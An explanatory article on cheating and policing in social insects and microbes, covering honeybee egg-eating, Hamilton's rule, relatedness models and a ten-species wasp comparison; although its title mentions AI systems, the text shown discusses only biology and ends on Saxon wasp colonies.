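# Policing of cheaters in social insects and microbes, and whether AI systems could do the same

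## What cheating and policing mean in biology

In summer, a honeybee colony has tens of thousands of female workers and one queen, who lays nearly all the eggs. Occasionally a worker lays one too. She puts her head into an empty cell of the comb to inspect it, then backs in until the tip of her abdomen touches the bottom. Laying takes 30 to 45 seconds, according to the reference entry *Worker egg laying*. Another worker usually eats the egg within an hour.

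Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how fast worker-laid eggs disappear. He moved eggs from a colony without a queen into two colonies that had one, then counted the survivors every 15 minutes for two hours. About 2.6% of the remaining eggs vanished each minute. At that rate, half are gone after 27 minutes and four in five after an hour.

A cheater is an individual or strain that gains from others' cooperation while contributing less than its share. Policing is behaviour by members of a group that removes or reduces a cheater's gains. Biologists call it worker policing when insect workers destroy other workers' eggs or attack the workers that lay them. Researchers have looked for cheating and policing in bees, wasps, ants, slime moulds and bacteria. The puzzle behind this work is that cooperation looks unstable. A member that takes the benefits without contributing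 should leave more descendants than its neighbours, and after enough generations there should be no cooperators left to exploit.

### Who counts as a cheater

An organism can live off another without cheating. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, reserve the word "cooperation" for behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. An elephant's dung feeds the dung beetle, but the elephant would produce it anyway, so the elephant isn't cooperating and the beetle isn't taking an unfair share. Similarly, Strassmann and Queller (2011), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Control of Cheating in a Social Microbe*, note that a lion exploits a gazelle but doesn't cheat it, because there is no expectation that the lion will cooperate.

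The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* shows how cooperation can be expected of organisms without minds. It lives as single cells until food runs out. Then the cells gather, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that holds up the rest as spores. The fair share for a strain that supplies half the cells is half the spores, so if it ends up with 60%, it has cheated its partner.

Cheating in bacteria often involves a public good, a product that takes resources to make and benefits neighbours as well as its producer, such as a secreted enzyme. Many bacteria release molecules called siderophores, which scavenge iron from the surroundings. A cell that stops making them saves resources and can still take up iron that its neighbours' siderophores have captured.

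"Cheater" describes effects on fitness (roughly, reproductive success) and implies nothing about intention. Strassmann and Queller point out that an amoeba has no nervous system with which to intend anything. Some biologists dislike the word because it suggests intention. Ghoul, Griffin and West defend it in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*. They argue that selection produces organisms that behave as though they were maximising something, so biologists can describe their strategies without attributing thoughts to them.

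If cheaters are defined by their effects, the same mutant can be a cheater among some strains but not others. The experiments in *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2018) used two strains of a common bacterium and, from each, a mutant that had stopped making its siderophore. When each mutant competed with its own parent strain, the parent died out in all six replicate populations. When the mutants competed with the other strain's cooperators, the mutants died out in all six populations in one pairing and five of six in the other. The mutants were therefore cheaters only against their parent strains, although they were equally unproductive in both settings.

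A partner that contributes little is therefore not necessarily a cheater. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), a review of partnerships between species such as plants and their pollinators, found many reports of low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that any of them met its criteria for cheating.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Why would an animal give up its own reproduction at all? The standard answer comes from the British biologist W. D. Hamilton, who in 1964 worked out when selection favours helping at a cost to oneself. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

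rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the two are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is zero between strangers and one half between full sisters in birds or mammals.

Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own so that her full sister can raise three more than she otherwise would. Then rB is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick she gives up, so selection favours helping. If the recipient is only a half-sister, r drops to ¼ and rB to 0.75, so selection favours raising her own chick instead. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Helping the full sister changes the bird's inclusive fitness by −1 + 1.5, a gain of half a chick. Genes that lead to helping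 become more common when helping produces a net gain, so the bird doesn't need to calculate any of this.

Policing lowers C in Hamilton's rule. Suppose other birds would destroy nine in ten of the chicks our helper might raise for herself. By helping, she now gives up only a tenth of a chick, so selection favours helping even the half-sister, since 0.75 is far more than 0.1. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, argue that coercion in many insect colonies similarly lowers what a worker can gain by reproducing, relative to what she gains by helping. Selection can then favour acquiescence, in which workers give up a selfish act because policing leaves them too little to gain from it. Models are needed to work out how effective the policing has to be. Hamilton's rule still applies, because relatedness affects both who helps and who polices.

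### Why an unmated worker can have sons

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can still gain from laying eggs because of haplodiploidy, the system of sex determination in bees, wasps and ants. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains that unfertilised eggs develop into males and fertilised eggs into females. A male therefore has no father and carries one set of chromosomes, while his sisters carry two. An unmated worker with functioning ovaries can produce sons, though not normally daughters.

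Haplodiploidy also changes the relatedness between sisters. A father has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter, so sisters with the same father share all the genes they got from him, which make up half of their genes. They also share, on average, half of the genes they got from their mother. Their relatedness is therefore ½ + ¼ = ¾, compared with ½ for ordinary full sisters. But a honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so two of her daughters have the same father only about one time in ten, and average relatedness falls to ¼ + (1/10 × ½) = 0.3. The number of mates matters for policing because it also determines whether a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons or to other workers' sons.

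### Restraints that are not policing

Cheaters can stay rare without anyone acting against them, most simply when groups consist of close relatives. Strassmann and Queller describe a mutant of *D. discoideum*, lacking a gene called *fbxA*, that produces more than its share of the spores in mixed groups but cannot make spores alone. The more of the mutant a group contains, the fewer spores the whole group produces. The mutant can spread where strains mix freely, but where each group descends from one or a few similar cells, it is mostly among copies of itself and has few others to exploit.

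Groups of relatives can form because offspring stay near their parents, or through kin recognition, in which individuals use a cue to tell relatives from non-relatives and treat the two differently. In *Dictyostelium purpureum*, a relative of *D. discoideum*, cells sort strongly by strain into separate groups. The sorting is weaker in *D. discoideum*, where the likely cue is a pair of highly variable proteins on the cell surface. Kin recognition is easy to confuse with policing because both can exclude a cheater, but kin recognition depends on ancestry rather than behavior. It therefore treats cooperative and cheating strangers alike, and it can miss a cheater that arises by mutation within the family, because that cheater still carries the family's cue.

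Some cooperators are hard to exploit. In another experiment that Strassmann and Queller report, researchers repeatedly exposed a large pool of random mutants to the same cheater strain, replacing the cheater with fresh stock each round so that it could not evolve. Several mutants emerged that the cheater could no longer cheat. They did not cheat their own ancestor either, and the team named them "noble resistors". Resistance comes close to policing, since a cheater surrounded by resistant cells gains nothing, but a resistant cell protects only its own share, and the cheater can still exploit a susceptible neighbour.

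Some genes do more than one job, a property called pleiotropy. *D. discoideum* cells that lack the adhesion gene *csaA* stick to each other less. This gives them an advantage on a laboratory plate, apparently because they slip back from the tip of the moving group, and cells at the tip become stalk. On soil, they seem to stick too weakly to join the group at all. *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions* (2018) describes a similar case in the bacterium *P. aeruginosa*, where one control system switches on both a secreted enzyme, which is a public good, and an enzyme that the cell keeps for its own nutrition. A mutant that shuts the system down saves the resources needed to make the public good but loses the private enzyme.

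Whether pleiotropy is a kind of enforcement is partly a question of taste. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) call it "self-enforcement" in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, which seems reasonable for their purpose of comparing everything from genomes to societies. But pleiotropy is not policing, because the penalty comes from the cheater's own genes rather than from other members of the group.

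### Policing and punishment

"Punishment" and "policing" mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers distinguish them by their effect on the offender's later behaviour. In their glossary, punishment deters its recipient from acting selfishly in the future. Policing targets defectors but "need not directly prevent individuals from acting selfishly in the future". They use "coercion" to cover both.

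Punishment also has a stricter definition, which the review *Punishment* takes from the zoologists Clutton-Brock and Parker. Under this definition, the victim of a cheat accepts a temporary loss to impose a loss on the cheat. The cheat then cooperates more with the victim, who gains overall. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* is close to a textbook example. It eats parasites off larger reef fish but sometimes cheats by eating their mucus. The larger fish chase cleaners that do this, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that these cleaners are then less likely to eat mucus.

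Policing does not always punish the cheater. When a honeybee worker eats another worker's egg, the bee that laid it is unharmed, may be elsewhere in the hive, and can lay again the next day. Any decline in laying happens over many generations, as selection reduces the proportion of workers that try. In some ants, by contrast, workers attack the layer herself and her ovaries can shrink as a result, so the same act is both policing and punishment. A bacterium killed by a neighbour's toxin cannot change its behaviour afterwards. Papers on microbes do not always separate the two terms. *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* (2019), for example, describes policing as enforcement in which cooperators punish cheaters. The distinction is worth keeping, because otherwise every worker that keeps laying would look like evidence that policing had failed.

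### What it takes to show policing

To call an act policing, a researcher needs evidence that it lowers the cheater's reproductive success and that cooperators cause the loss. A falling egg count isn't enough, because some eggs die on their own and a count can't show who removed the rest.

Even the honeybee evidence had this kind of gap. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, noted that studies of natural honeybee colonies had followed batches of eggs without observing the laying or the killing, and that most other work had relied on eggs or workers brought in from queenless colonies. So they filmed wasps in eight colonies with an infrared camera under the comb, recording each colony for 16 hours, and checked the cells by eye every hour during the day. A wasp eating an egg kept her head deep in the cell for about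 40 seconds, compared with about three for a routine visit. Half of the worker-laid eggs were gone within 40 minutes of laying, while 96% of the queen's eggs were unharmed at the end. The film directly showed who laid many of the eggs and who ate them.

The act must also be more than a side effect of housekeeping. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite an experiment in which honeybee workers left the queen's dead eggs alone, which suggests that workers who remove eggs are not just clearing out dead ones. Competition between workers is harder to rule out. In five of the wasp attacks on laying workers, the attacker had just laid an egg herself. Ågren and colleagues count an action as enforcement only if it evolved at least in part to reduce selfishness, and they allow that some worker policing may be a by-product of rivalry between workers. Film of an attack can show how it affected the victim's reproduction,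 but not why the behaviour evolved.

Sometimes there may be no cheater, even when a behavior looks like policing. Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* eat eggs laid by other workers, but according to *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024), workers are very unlikely to lay at all while a fertile queen is present. Even without a queen, they took about 60 days to produce their first eggs, and between 32% and 58% of queenless groups laid none within 160 days. The study suggests a simpler explanation, that the ants may destroy any egg that does not smell like the colony's own.

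## Honeybee workers that eat each other's eggs

Biologists first found worker policing in the honeybee, where they looked for it because of a prediction about relatedness. The entomologist C. K. Starr in 1984 and Francis Ratnieks in 1988 compared how closely a worker is related to each kind of male her colony might raise: her own sons, the queen's sons (her brothers) and other workers' sons (her nephews).

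### Brothers and nephews

A worker's son has a ½ chance of carrying a copy of a randomly chosen gene of hers, because he receives half of her genes. Her brother has a ¼ chance, because there is a ½ chance that she inherited the gene from their mother and a ½ chance that their mother passed the same copy to him. The number of males the queen mated with doesn't affect the brother's chance, because he has no father.

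It does make a difference for nephews. If the queen has k mates who father equal numbers of daughters, the average relatedness between sisters is 1/4 + 1/(2k). A sister passes on half of her genes to her son, so

relatedness to another worker's son = ½ × (1/4 + 1/(2k)) = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

| Queen's mates (k) | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to the queen's son |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
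| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Suppose a worker eats another worker's egg and the queen then lays a male egg in the empty cell. If the queen mated once, the worker has swapped a closer relative for a more distant one. With two mates the swap makes no difference, and with more than two the worker is, on average, more closely related to the new male. With ten mates, the average gain in relatedness is 0.10 per male, so replacing ten nephews with ten brothers is worth as much to the worker as two extra sons of her own.

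The nephew figures are averages. If the queen has mated with ten males, about nine in ten of a worker's sisters are half-sisters, whose sons are related to the worker by only 0.125, while a full sister's son is related by 0.375. A worker gains on average by eating other workers' eggs as long as she can tell them from the queen's, even if she doesn't know which sister laid them.

A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5 however often the queen mates, so she can gain both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs. The queen also gains from policing, because she is related by 0.5 to her sons and only 0.25 to her grandsons. But Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues note in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (2004) that queens police in species with small colonies, and honeybee colonies are very large.

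Besides relatedness, productivity is a possible reason to police. If laying workers neglect other tasks, stopping them can raise the colony's output, which could favour policing even where the queen mates once. The honeybee was a good species to study first because the relatedness argument gives a clear prediction for it.

### Moving eggs between colonies

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They knew that only about one honeybee male in a thousand is a worker's son. When they gave colonies male eggs from both queens and workers, the bees discriminated strongly against the workers' eggs.

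*Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* (Kärcher and Ratnieks, 2014) describes such experiments, in which researchers used forceps to move eggs into test cells, mostly in colonies unrelated to the bees that had laid them. Workers killed about 98% of the worker-laid eggs and about 50% of the queen-laid ones. Because the receiving colonies were mostly unrelated to both kinds of egg, their workers must have been responding to some general difference between queens' eggs and workers' eggs, not simply protecting their own queen's eggs.

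The workers' eggs might have been less healthy, so Ratnieks and Visscher incubated queen-laid and worker-laid eggs in dishes with wet cotton. The two kinds hatched at similar rates, according to *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee* (2009), but this result later turned out to depend on the wet cotton. Ratnieks and Visscher also found that workers treat the larvae of queens and workers alike, so a worker's son that hatches is safe from policing.

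The loss of half the queen's eggs might mean that policing is very wasteful, or that workers are more likely to reject any egg that has been moved with forceps into a strange colony. The experiment also couldn't show how often workers lay in an ordinary colony, because the researchers supplied the eggs.

### How many eggs workers lay

If only one male in a thousand is a worker's son, workers may have almost stopped laying, or they may lay often while their nestmates eat nearly all the eggs. Visscher tried to find out which is true of honeybees by collecting eggs before other workers had time to remove them all.

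To tell who had laid each egg, Visscher used an enzyme called malate dehydrogenase, which comes in several genetic variants. For more than 24 hours after laying, a honeybee egg contains only its mother's variants. He chose four colonies whose queens had two copies of an uncommon variant, while most of the workers had also inherited a different one from their fathers. Any egg with a variant that the queen lacked must have been laid by a worker.

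In the summer of 1991 he placed combs of the larger cells used for raising males in the middle of each colony's brood area. He collected the eggs every two hours during the day, or after 16 hours overnight. Eight of the 413 eggs from the two-hour collections could not have been the queen's, compared with only four of the 1,549 from the overnight collections.

These counts miss some of the workers' eggs, because about a sixth of the workers he sampled had the same enzyme type as their queen. After correcting for this, he estimated that workers had laid 2.75% of the eggs in the two-hour collections and 0.29% of those in the overnight collections.

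To work back to the moment of laying, Visscher used the removal rate from his separate test, 0.026 per minute. At that rate, the chance that an egg is still there t minutes after laying is e^(−0.026t). The eggs on the comb were of different ages, so he averaged this chance over the whole interval of T minutes:

share of worker-laid eggs still present = (1 − e^(−0.026T)) / (0.026T)

After two hours (T = 120) the share is about 0.31, and dividing 2.75% by 0.31 gives roughly 9%. After 16 hours (T = 960) it is about 0.04, and dividing 0.29% by 0.04 gives roughly 7%. Visscher fitted a single starting value to both sets of collections and got a best fit of 7.4% of male eggs, though values from about 4% to 14% were consistent with the data.

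Twelve eggs is a small sample for these conclusions, and seven of the eight from the two-hour collections came from one colony. Visscher's simulations gave no evidence that colonies differed, but with so few eggs they could easily have missed a difference. The removal rate came from 92 eggs in two colonies, and other experiments had found both slower and faster removal. He also collected no eggs during the swarming season, when colonies divide, although he saw no sign in earlier data that workers lay more at that time.

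Still, 7% is close to what earlier work implied. If one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, and fewer than one worker-laid egg in a hundred survives, then workers must lay roughly a tenth of the male eggs.

However, removal must slow down over time. Eggs take about 72 hours to hatch, and at a constant rate of 0.026 per minute, an egg's chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 10^48, yet some workers' sons do grow up. Visscher suggested that the difference between the two kinds of egg may fade, or that workers may be less choosy about older eggs. Some workers' eggs may also be more acceptable from the start.

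A few workers could lay all these eggs. Visscher dissected 3,176 workers from three other colonies and found none with a full-sized egg, and 96.5% had completely undeveloped ovaries. He estimated that a laying worker produces at most 5 to 10 eggs a day, so fewer than 0.01% of the workers, or fewer than four bees in a colony of 40,000, could account for all the worker-laid eggs.

Honeybee colonies therefore show both restraint and policing. Almost all workers refrain from laying, but the few that do lay produce a steady supply of eggs, which other workers eat.

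### Why so few workers try

To test whether relatedness alone could explain this restraint, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculated how many workers should lay if nobody ate their eggs. In their model, a colony has e workers that only lay eggs and w workers that do the colony's other work. A worker that switches to laying replaces some of the colony's males with her own sons. Her gain is (r_s − r_m)/e, where r_s is her relatedness to her sons and r_m is her relatedness to the average male the colony raises.

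Her switch also costs the colony 1/w of its labour, so it raises fewer males and fewer new queens. The cost to her is (r_f + r_m)/w, where r_f is her relatedness to the new queens, who are her sisters. Selection should increase the number of layers until the gain and the cost are equal:

(r_s − r_m)/e = (r_f + r_m)/w

Rearranging gives the proportion of workers that lay:

e/(e + w) = (r_s − r_m)/(r_f + r_s)

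In a large colony without policing, the workers' eggs would far outnumber the queen's, and nearly every male would be a worker's son. This changes the values in the formula. When workers produce all the males, a male's expected genetic contribution to later generations is twice as large, relative to a female's, as when queens produce them all. Weighting relatedness by that contribution raises r_s from ½ to 1. It also makes r_m equal to r, the relatedness between sisters, and r_f is r as well. The result is

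proportion of workers laying = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

With one mate, r is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay. With two mates, r is 0.5 and 33% should lay, and with ten mates, r is 0.3 and 54% should lay. Multiple mating gives workers more reason to lay, because the relatives harmed are more distant, but also more reason to eat each other's eggs.

These percentages assume that the colony's output falls in proportion to the number of workers laying. Wenseleers and colleagues also allow for a steeper fall, in which output is (1 − z)^c when a proportion z of the workers lay. The formula then becomes (1 − r)/(1 + (2c − 1)r). If c is 5, so that output drops by about two-fifths when a tenth of the workers lay, the predicted share of honeybee workers that lay is still 19%. Relatedness and a fairly severe loss of output together don't come close to explaining why hardly any workers lay.

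When a honeybee colony loses its queen, policing normally stops and workers no longer eat each other's eggs. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, about 40% of workers lay in queenless colonies, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% in colonies with a queen. The queenless colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out.

For a queenless colony, the model of Wenseleers and colleagues predicts 70%, because laying then reduces only the number of males and not the number of new queens. The observed 40% is a little over half of that. Ratnieks and Wenseleers say that 40% is close to the predicted 54%, but that prediction is for a colony that has a queen and no policing. If laying reduced the colony's output more steeply, the queenless prediction would be closer to 40% (c = 4 gives 37%), but choosing c to fit the observation doesn't test the model.

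A colony that loses its queen also loses her pheromones, the chemical signals that workers respond to by keeping their ovaries inactive, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the missing signals from that of the missing policing. The two explanations are compatible, though. Wenseleers and colleagues argue that the pheromone signals the queen's presence rather than forcing workers to be sterile, and that selection has favoured workers that respond by not laying, because their eggs would probably be eaten.

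One unusual colony helps to show that this restraint is an evolved response rather than something each bee learns. In *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, Châline, Martin and Ratnieks report a colony that kept policing after it lost its queen. Yet 12.6% of its workers had active ovaries, more than a hundred times the usual proportion in a colony with a queen. If workers held back because they had seen eggs disappear, they should have held back here too. But this is only one colony, and 12.6% is well below 40%, so policing may still have a smaller effect within a worker's lifetime.

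How effective must policing be before no worker gains by laying? Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, introduced the term acquiescence and worked out the threshold. They took a colony of 35,000 workers whose queen lays as many male eggs as 25 laying workers would. Let S be the chance that a worker's egg survives policing, relative to a queen's egg. The first worker to lay replaces S/25 of the queen's sons with her own, and the colony loses 1/35,000 of its output. Laying doesn't pay if

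(S/25) × (0.5 − 0.25) < (1/35,000) × (0.25 + 0.3)

This requires S to be below about 0.0016, or one egg in 640, so policing must remove more than 99.8% of workers' eggs. The threshold is this high because one bee's labour matters very little to such a large colony, and even a tiny chance of raising a son can therefore be worth taking.

Policing in real honeybees doesn't seem to reach that level. Wenseleers and colleagues estimate that it is about 99% effective, because workers lay 7% of male eggs but only 0.1% of adult males are workers' sons. This fits the fact that a few workers still lay. But it creates a problem for the model, because at 99% effectiveness, with the same values for the colony, their equation predicts that about 47% of workers lay. That is hardly less than with no policing, and hundreds of times the real figure.

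Laying must have some other disadvantage that deters workers, or the model must understate the disadvantages it includes. If each laying worker cancelled out the contribution of six ordinary workers, the threshold would drop to about 99%. Attacks on laying workers could also matter. Visscher notes that honeybee workers are aggressive towards sisters with developing ovaries, and the models include only egg-eating. There is good evidence that policing favours restraint, and across ten species fewer workers lay where policing is more effective. In the honeybee, though, egg-eating at the measured rate doesn't explain why almost no workers lay.

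### How workers tell the eggs apart

To police by eating eggs, workers need a cue that distinguishes the queen's eggs from those laid by workers. The queen and the policing workers both benefit if her eggs carry a recognisable mark, but a laying worker would benefit from copying it. A reliable mark must therefore be one that most workers can't produce, although workers in a few unusual lineages lay eggs that escape policing.

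Most researchers have looked for a chemical on the egg's surface. One candidate is the secretion of the queen's Dufour's gland, in the abdomen, or perhaps only the esters in it. Queens' and workers' eggs also carry different mixtures of hydrocarbons, the waxy compounds that many insects use for recognition, but these seem to matter little for policing in honeybees. *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals* (2009), which also reviews the honeybee work, concludes that researchers had searched extensively without conclusively identifying the honeybee's signal.

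Policing workers might recognize workers' eggs by detecting that they are starting to dry out, even if they would still have hatched, rather than by a special mark. In the experiments reported in *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee*, dry air harmed workers' eggs more than queens' eggs. Workers' eggs also hatched later in two out of three trials, perhaps because workers lay them before the eggs are fully mature. When the study appeared, nobody had tested whether policing workers can detect drying eggs.

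Most of these comparisons also used workers' eggs from queenless colonies, where workers lay thousands. Policing concerns the eggs laid by the few workers that lay while a queen is present, and those eggs may differ from the ones tested.

### The cost of mistakes

Workers sometimes mistake a queen's egg for a worker's egg and eat their own brother or sister. If they destroyed half of the queen's eggs, as the forceps experiments suggested, policing would do the colony a lot of harm. Kärcher and Ratnieks therefore measured what happened to queens' eggs that nobody had moved. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs from the cells used for males and 4.1% from the cells used for workers. Moving the eggs with forceps probably caused most of the losses in the earlier experiments.

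The queen also replaces most of the lost eggs. Within three days she had laid a new egg in 85% of the emptied male cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells, so only about 1.4% of her eggs in male cells and 1.6% of those in worker cells were lost without a replacement in that time. The loss over the full egg stage would be somewhat higher, since the measurements left out one day. Each time, the colony loses only an egg and a few days' use of the cell, because it has not yet fed a larva.

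### Do workers only clear away bad eggs?

The most serious challenge to the policing explanation came from Pirk and colleagues in 2004, who suggested that workers remove so many of each other's eggs mostly because so many are dead. To keep conditions close to natural, they put pieces of comb with eggs into wire-mesh pockets that bees couldn't enter, and hung them inside the brood area of strong colonies. As *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee* recounts, 81.0% of the queens' eggs hatched but only 22.8% of the workers' eggs did.

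But workers don't seek out dead eggs. When Beekman and Oldroyd killed queens' eggs with carbon dioxide in 2005, the eggs disappeared no faster than untreated ones.

The hatching figures also show that housekeeping doesn't fully explain why workers remove the eggs. If they removed only the eggs that were going to fail, about 23 in every 100 worker-laid eggs should survive even by Pirk's count, but only one or two do in colonies with a queen.

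It is still unclear whether workers' eggs are less viable than queens' eggs. Of four earlier studies, two found that fewer workers' eggs hatched, one found no difference, and one found that slightly fewer queens' eggs hatched. The 2009 study traced at least part of the disagreement to humidity. In its trial of 1,080 eggs at 30%, 75% and 99% relative humidity, among eggs that had not been moved with forceps, queens' eggs did better than workers' eggs only at 30%. Queens' eggs also did better in three of four other trials, run at about 50%. Ratnieks and Visscher's wet cotton would have kept the air close to saturation, which explains why their control showed no difference.

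Humidity between combs in the middle of the brood area is most often around 40%, which would be low enough to harm workers' eggs. But male cells are usually at the edge of the brood area, where the air is slightly damper, and bees sometimes put drops of water on the walls of cells that contain eggs. Another team incubated workers' eggs inside hives, using a method similar to Pirk's, and 60% hatched.

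If workers' eggs do often fail, that could still help to explain why policing evolved. An egg that won't hatch wastes its cell for days, so workers could benefit from removing all worker-laid eggs, even if the cue they use doesn't indicate whether a particular egg is alive. The carbon dioxide test doesn't rule this out, because it shows only what workers respond to. The whole colony would benefit, however many males the queen had mated with. This explanation and the relatedness explanation both predict that honeybee workers should eat each other's eggs, so the honeybee alone can't show how much each factor has contributed.

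## Policing in wasps and ants

Wasps and ants vary more than honeybees do. The queen mates once in some species and several times in others, and colonies range from a few dozen workers to several thousand. Biologists can therefore test whether policing and egg-laying by workers vary with relatedness or with something else.

### Ten species compared

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. These were the only ten species for which researchers had measured how closely the workers are related, how effectively the colony polices, and how many workers lay. A worker counted as a layer if the largest egg in her ovaries had grown to at least half its full size.

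The measure of policing was

effectiveness = 1 − w/q

where w is the share of worker-laid eggs that survive a trial and q is the share of queen-laid eggs that do. Dividing by q allows for eggs that disappear for other reasons, such as handling. In the common wasp, none of 120 worker-laid eggs lasted 16 hours, while 80 of 120 queen-laid eggs did, so policing was 100% effective.

For some species, the estimate of policing effectiveness instead compares the workers' share of male eggs with their share of adult males. Saxon wasp workers laid about 81% of the male eggs, but 35% of the adult males were their sons, which implies that policing was 87% effective. Workers can therefore still produce a third of the males under fairly strong policing if they lay enough eggs.

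| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with queen | Workers laying, without queen | Who polices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% | Workers |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% | Workers |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% | Workers |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% | Both |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87% | 11.9% | 12% | Both |
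| Hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% | Workers |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% | Both |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 93% | 5.7% | 11% | Queen |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8.0% | 8% | Both |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% | Both |

Fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing is more effective (correlation −0.94). Closely related species may resemble each other because they share ancestors, so Wenseleers and Ratnieks repeated the test on differences between branches of the family tree, and the result held. Workers in the well-policed species are physically able to lay, since many do so once the queen is gone.

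The comparison covers only ten species and can't prove that policing caused the restraint. Colonies without queens help test this, because policing stops in them. But in the Norwegian and Saxon wasps, the share of workers that lay eggs hardly changes without a queen, even though colonies with a queen destroy around nine in ten of the workers' eggs. In the paper wasp, slightly more workers lay when the queen is present.

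The share of workers that lay eggs rises at least fourfold without a queen in only four species (the honeybee, the German wasp, the common wasp and the hornet), which are also the four where policing is at least 98% effective. This fits the model of acquiescence, in which policing has to be almost perfect before laying stops being worthwhile.

### Why the effect of relatedness reverses

Wenseleers and Ratnieks found that in colonies with a queen, more workers lay eggs in species where relatedness is high (a correlation of 0.82). This is the opposite of what would be expected if workers held back purely for the sake of their relatives. Colonies without a queen did fit that expectation, with fewer workers laying where relatedness is high (−0.79).

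The reversal makes sense because relatedness affects laying in two ways. High relatedness directly favours restraint, since laying then harms closer relatives, while low relatedness favours policing, which also reduces laying. Both effects operate in colonies with a queen, where policing has the larger effect in these ten species. Colonies without a queen have no policing, so only the direct effect remains.

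The model of Wenseleers and colleagues, which predicted that 70% of workers lay in queenless honeybee colonies, also shows how large the direct effect should be in other species. In the notation used for the honeybee, a laying worker's gain is (r_s − r_m)/e and, with no new queens to lose, her cost is r_m/w. Her relatedness to her own sons is ½. All the colony's males are workers' sons, so her relatedness to an average male is r/2. Setting gain equal to cost gives

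proportion of workers laying = 1 − r

The model predicts about 50% for the common wasp and 25% for the paper wasp, and the observed figures are 30% and 26%. Most species, like the honeybee, fall well short of the prediction, so the model predicts the direction correctly but not the amounts.

If the explanation is right, policing should also be more effective where relatedness is low, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlation is −0.60, which is statistically significant by the usual standard only because Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested for an effect in the predicted direction alone. The hornet is a clear exception, since its workers police about as well as honeybees do even though its queens mostly mate once.

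### The dispute over relatedness

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, had already argued that biologists were overestimating the importance of relatedness. They gathered genetic data on who had produced the males in 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps) and worked out whether workers in each species are more closely related to workers' sons or to queens' sons. If relatedness determines who produces the males, workers should produce them in species where workers are more closely related to workers' sons, and in the other species policing should ensure that the queen produces them.

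Hammond and Keller found no significant relationship, and the trend was slightly opposite to the theory's prediction. In 43 of the 50 species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's sons, yet in 30 of those 43 species, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that workers must police each other mainly because worker reproduction harms the colony. They also suspected that policing seemed linked to multiple mating largely because researchers had looked for policing in species where the theory predicted it.

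Their sample, however, included only seven species in which relatedness favours policing. When they divided the species into two groups by relatedness and allowed for common ancestry, they had three independent comparisons. They calculated that their main analysis could probably have detected a large effect but had a fair chance of missing a moderate one.

A later analysis of 90 species did find a large difference. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that workers' sons make up, on average, 0.14% of adult males in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% in species where the reverse is true. Data from 48 species also show that worker policing is more common where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons. Both results hold after allowing for common ancestry.

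A hundredfold difference is hard to square with the view that relatedness has no effect. But 14% is still low. If only relatedness mattered, workers in that group of species would have no reason to stop each other, and we would expect them to produce far more of the males. Hammond and Keller were right that something else is limiting them. They allow that relatedness may work together with costs, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation is unexplained. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), a mathematical treatment of the problem, still describes the precise conditions for policing to evolve as unclear.

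### A test within one species

Species that differ in mating habits also differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one species should be more convincing. Some Saxon wasp queens mate with one male and others with a few. If the relatedness explanation is right and workers can tell which kind of queen they have, they should police only under a queen that has mated several times. Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that Saxon wasps do this, and their result became favourite evidence for the explanation.

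Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, again looked for a correlation between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons, using 23 colonies from Denmark, 11 of which still had a queen. They found none. The share depended on how far the colony had developed and where in the nest the males grew up. Workers' sons made up about 10% of the males in the large cells, which also hold the new queens, and 57% of those in the small cells, which colonies first use for raising workers.

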